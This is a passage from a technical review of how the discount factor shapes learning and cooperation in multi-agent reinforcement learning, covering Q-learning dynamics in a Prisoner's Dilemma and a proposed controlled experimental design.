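| Zhang and colleagues | six simulated robots, PPO | below 1 in every task |
| Nguyen and colleagues | deep Q-network, plain rewards | 0.9998 and 1, nearly tied |
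| Nguyen and colleagues | deep Q-network, shifted rewards | 0.99 |

The last two rows are for the same program on a problem of the same size. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a larger γ covers long episodes better but makes learning less stable. Their evidence for instability comes mainly from the shifted rewards, where agents learned far more slowly at γ = 1 than at 0.99. With plain rewards, a higher γ improved the final policy and learning speed, though PPO agents in the same task gained nothing from it. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the PPO result partly to noisy returns. When they ran a fixed policy derived from theory, the variance of its returns stayed around 20 at γ = 0.99 but grew exponentially without discounting. So the best γ depends on the algorithm and the reward's offset, and single-agent performance often, but not always, peaks at a γ below 1.

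Incentives alone can also produce a peak at intermediate discount factors. In one example from Samiei and colleagues, an agent chooses between a reward of 10 now and a path with rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in successive steps. The second option is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A curve that rises and then falls as γ increases therefore does not prove that learning failed at high γ.

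### Cooperation that appears and then fades

When other agents are also learning, an agent's value estimates have to keep up with their changing policies, and a higher γ makes those estimates slower to adjust. At γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate takes thousands of updates to settle. If a partner changes its policy within a few hundred updates, the estimate is out of date before it settles.

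Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, isolated the effect of the discount factor γ on learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The two agents have no memory of past moves, so they can't retaliate. Each picks an action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's learned value and the temperature τ, here 1, sets how much the agent explores. Every action leads back to the same game, so the discounted future adds the same amount to the value of cooperating and of defecting. The equilibrium policy is therefore the same at every γ, and each agent cooperates on about 23 per cent of its moves because of exploration.

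The agents' behaviour still depended strongly on γ. In one run at γ = 0.8, they started out cooperating with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, moved to almost full cooperation, and stayed there for about two million steps. Then cooperation collapsed, and the agents eventually entered a permanent cycle in which they took turns defecting more.

The cooperative phase lasts because an agent updates only the estimate for the action it takes. While both agents cooperate, each one's estimate for cooperating climbs towards 3/(1−γ), which is 15 at γ = 0.8, and its estimate for defecting stays near its old level. If that level is 5, the agent defects about once in 22,000 moves, and each try raises the estimate by only 0.12 at the learning rate of 0.01 that Goll and colleagues used. Closing the gap takes roughly 200,000 moves. At γ = 0, the estimate for cooperating never exceeds 3, so the agent defects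 about once every 20 moves and soon learns that defecting earns a higher reward.

In their equations, which replace random updates with expected ones, a pair that starts out cooperating 90 per cent of the time at γ = 0.97 keeps cooperating for longer than any computer could simulate. A researcher who swept γ with such starting policies and stopped after a million steps would report that patience produces cooperation, even though the agents could not retaliate and their equilibrium was the same at every γ. This may partly explain why Q-learners without memory cooperated in some of the studies that Kasberger and colleagues cite.

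Starting estimates also matter. When they began at 25, the highest value any action could have at γ = 0.8, the agents tried both actions often and the cooperative phase disappeared. High starting estimates instead encouraged cooperation in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, where the agents could remember the last round and so had a cooperative strategy worth learning.

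At a temperature of 1, the permanent cycles appear when γ is above about 0.75, and the agents settle at the equilibrium when it is lower. The threshold depends on the temperature, and Goll and colleagues note that large batches or another exploration rule can reduce the problem. Their result also limits where the deterministic equations used for the small resource games apply. Those equations describe agents that update after a thousand or more interactions, and they contain no γ in a game with a single state.

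A flat cooperation curve is therefore weak evidence that learning has finished. Goll and colleagues recommend recording all the value estimates, because the estimate for the neglected action may still be changing while behaviour looks constant. If exploration fades during training, as it does in many experiments, agents can get stuck in a temporary phase that looks the same as an equilibrium in the final measurement.

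### A sweep that separates the causes

A controlled experiment could train groups at γ = 0.9, 0.97, 0.99, 0.997 and 0.999, with horizons of 10, 33, 100, 333 and 1,000 steps. Multiplying all rewards by 1−γ gives a steady reward of 1 per step the same value, 1, in every condition. The experimenter should also tune the learning rate separately for each γ, as Zhang and colleagues did for each of their configurations. If the differences in cooperation survive both changes, the size of the value estimates did not cause them. Rescaling needs an exploration rule that depends only on which action ranks highest, because with a fixed temperature it would make patient agents act more randomly, as it did in the two-state Prisoner's Dilemma of Barfuss, Donges and Kurths.

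After training, the experimenter freezes the agents and scores each group at all five discount factors and without discounting. A group trained at 0.9 may do badly over 1,000 steps but well over ten, which would mean that it learned what it was trained to do. Group scores alone can't show whether it did, because a cooperative group may earn more than a defecting one at any γ. The experimenter therefore replaces one agent in a group trained at 0.9 with an agent trained at 0.99 and scores the new agent at γ = 0.9. If it earns more than the agent it replaced, the group had not found the best behaviour for its own discount factor, and poor learning explains at least part of the result.

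The main control is a lone agent on the same map. Any fall in its performance at high γ must come from noise, accumulated errors, short rollouts or the actor-critic mismatch, since it has nobody to cooperate with. At low γ, its behavior should be compared with the earlier calculation of when restraint is worthwhile, because a lone Harvest agent has good reason to eat the last apple at γ = 0.9 under most of the regrowth rules considered earlier, but not at 0.99. To test whether changing partners cause the problem, the experimenter can also train one agent against a scripted partner that plays grim trigger. The partner's rule never changes, and the reciprocity threshold determines whether the agent should cooperate at each γ.

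Episode length should vary independently of γ, for example 1,000 and 3,000 steps with the same total amount of training. If episode length affects cooperation at a fixed γ when the code treats the cutoff as a real ending, but not when it keeps the next state's value, the artificial ending is responsible. A stricter test uses the equivalence between discounting and a random ending, which *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning Over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) explains. One set of groups trains with a discount factor γ, and another trains without discounting in a game that ends with probability 1−γ on each step. The incentives are the same and only the experience the agents learn from differs, so any difference in cooperation is an effect of learning.

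For actor-critic agents, repeating the runs at each γ with a second rollout length shows whether the result depends on the critic's value estimates for steps beyond the rollout. Comparing runs with and without the outer factor γᵗ in the actor's update shows whether the result depends on the mismatch between the discounted objective and the usual update, which omits that factor. Q-learning has no actor, so a pattern that appears with both methods is unlikely to come from this mismatch.

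Experiments should run each condition from two sets of policies, one that already cooperates and one that already defects. If both sets reach the same outcome, the starting point did not determine the result. If they reach different outcomes, either the game has two stable outcomes at that γ or one of the groups is still in a temporary phase. Running the experiments for ten times the usual length, while keeping some exploration and recording the value estimates, makes researchers much less likely to mistake a temporary phase for a stable one.

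The experimenter needs many independent runs, or seeds, because outcomes are often all or nothing. If half the runs at some γ end in cooperation, the estimated share has a standard error of 16 percentage points with ten runs, 9 with thirty, and 5 with a hundred. The report should show every run, because five cooperating groups and five defecting ones have the same mean as ten groups that cooperate half the time. Five discount factors, two episode lengths, two starting points and thirty seeds make 600 group runs, and the lone-agent control adds 300. The lone-agent runs should come first, because they show which values of γ the algorithm can handle before any computing time is used on groups.
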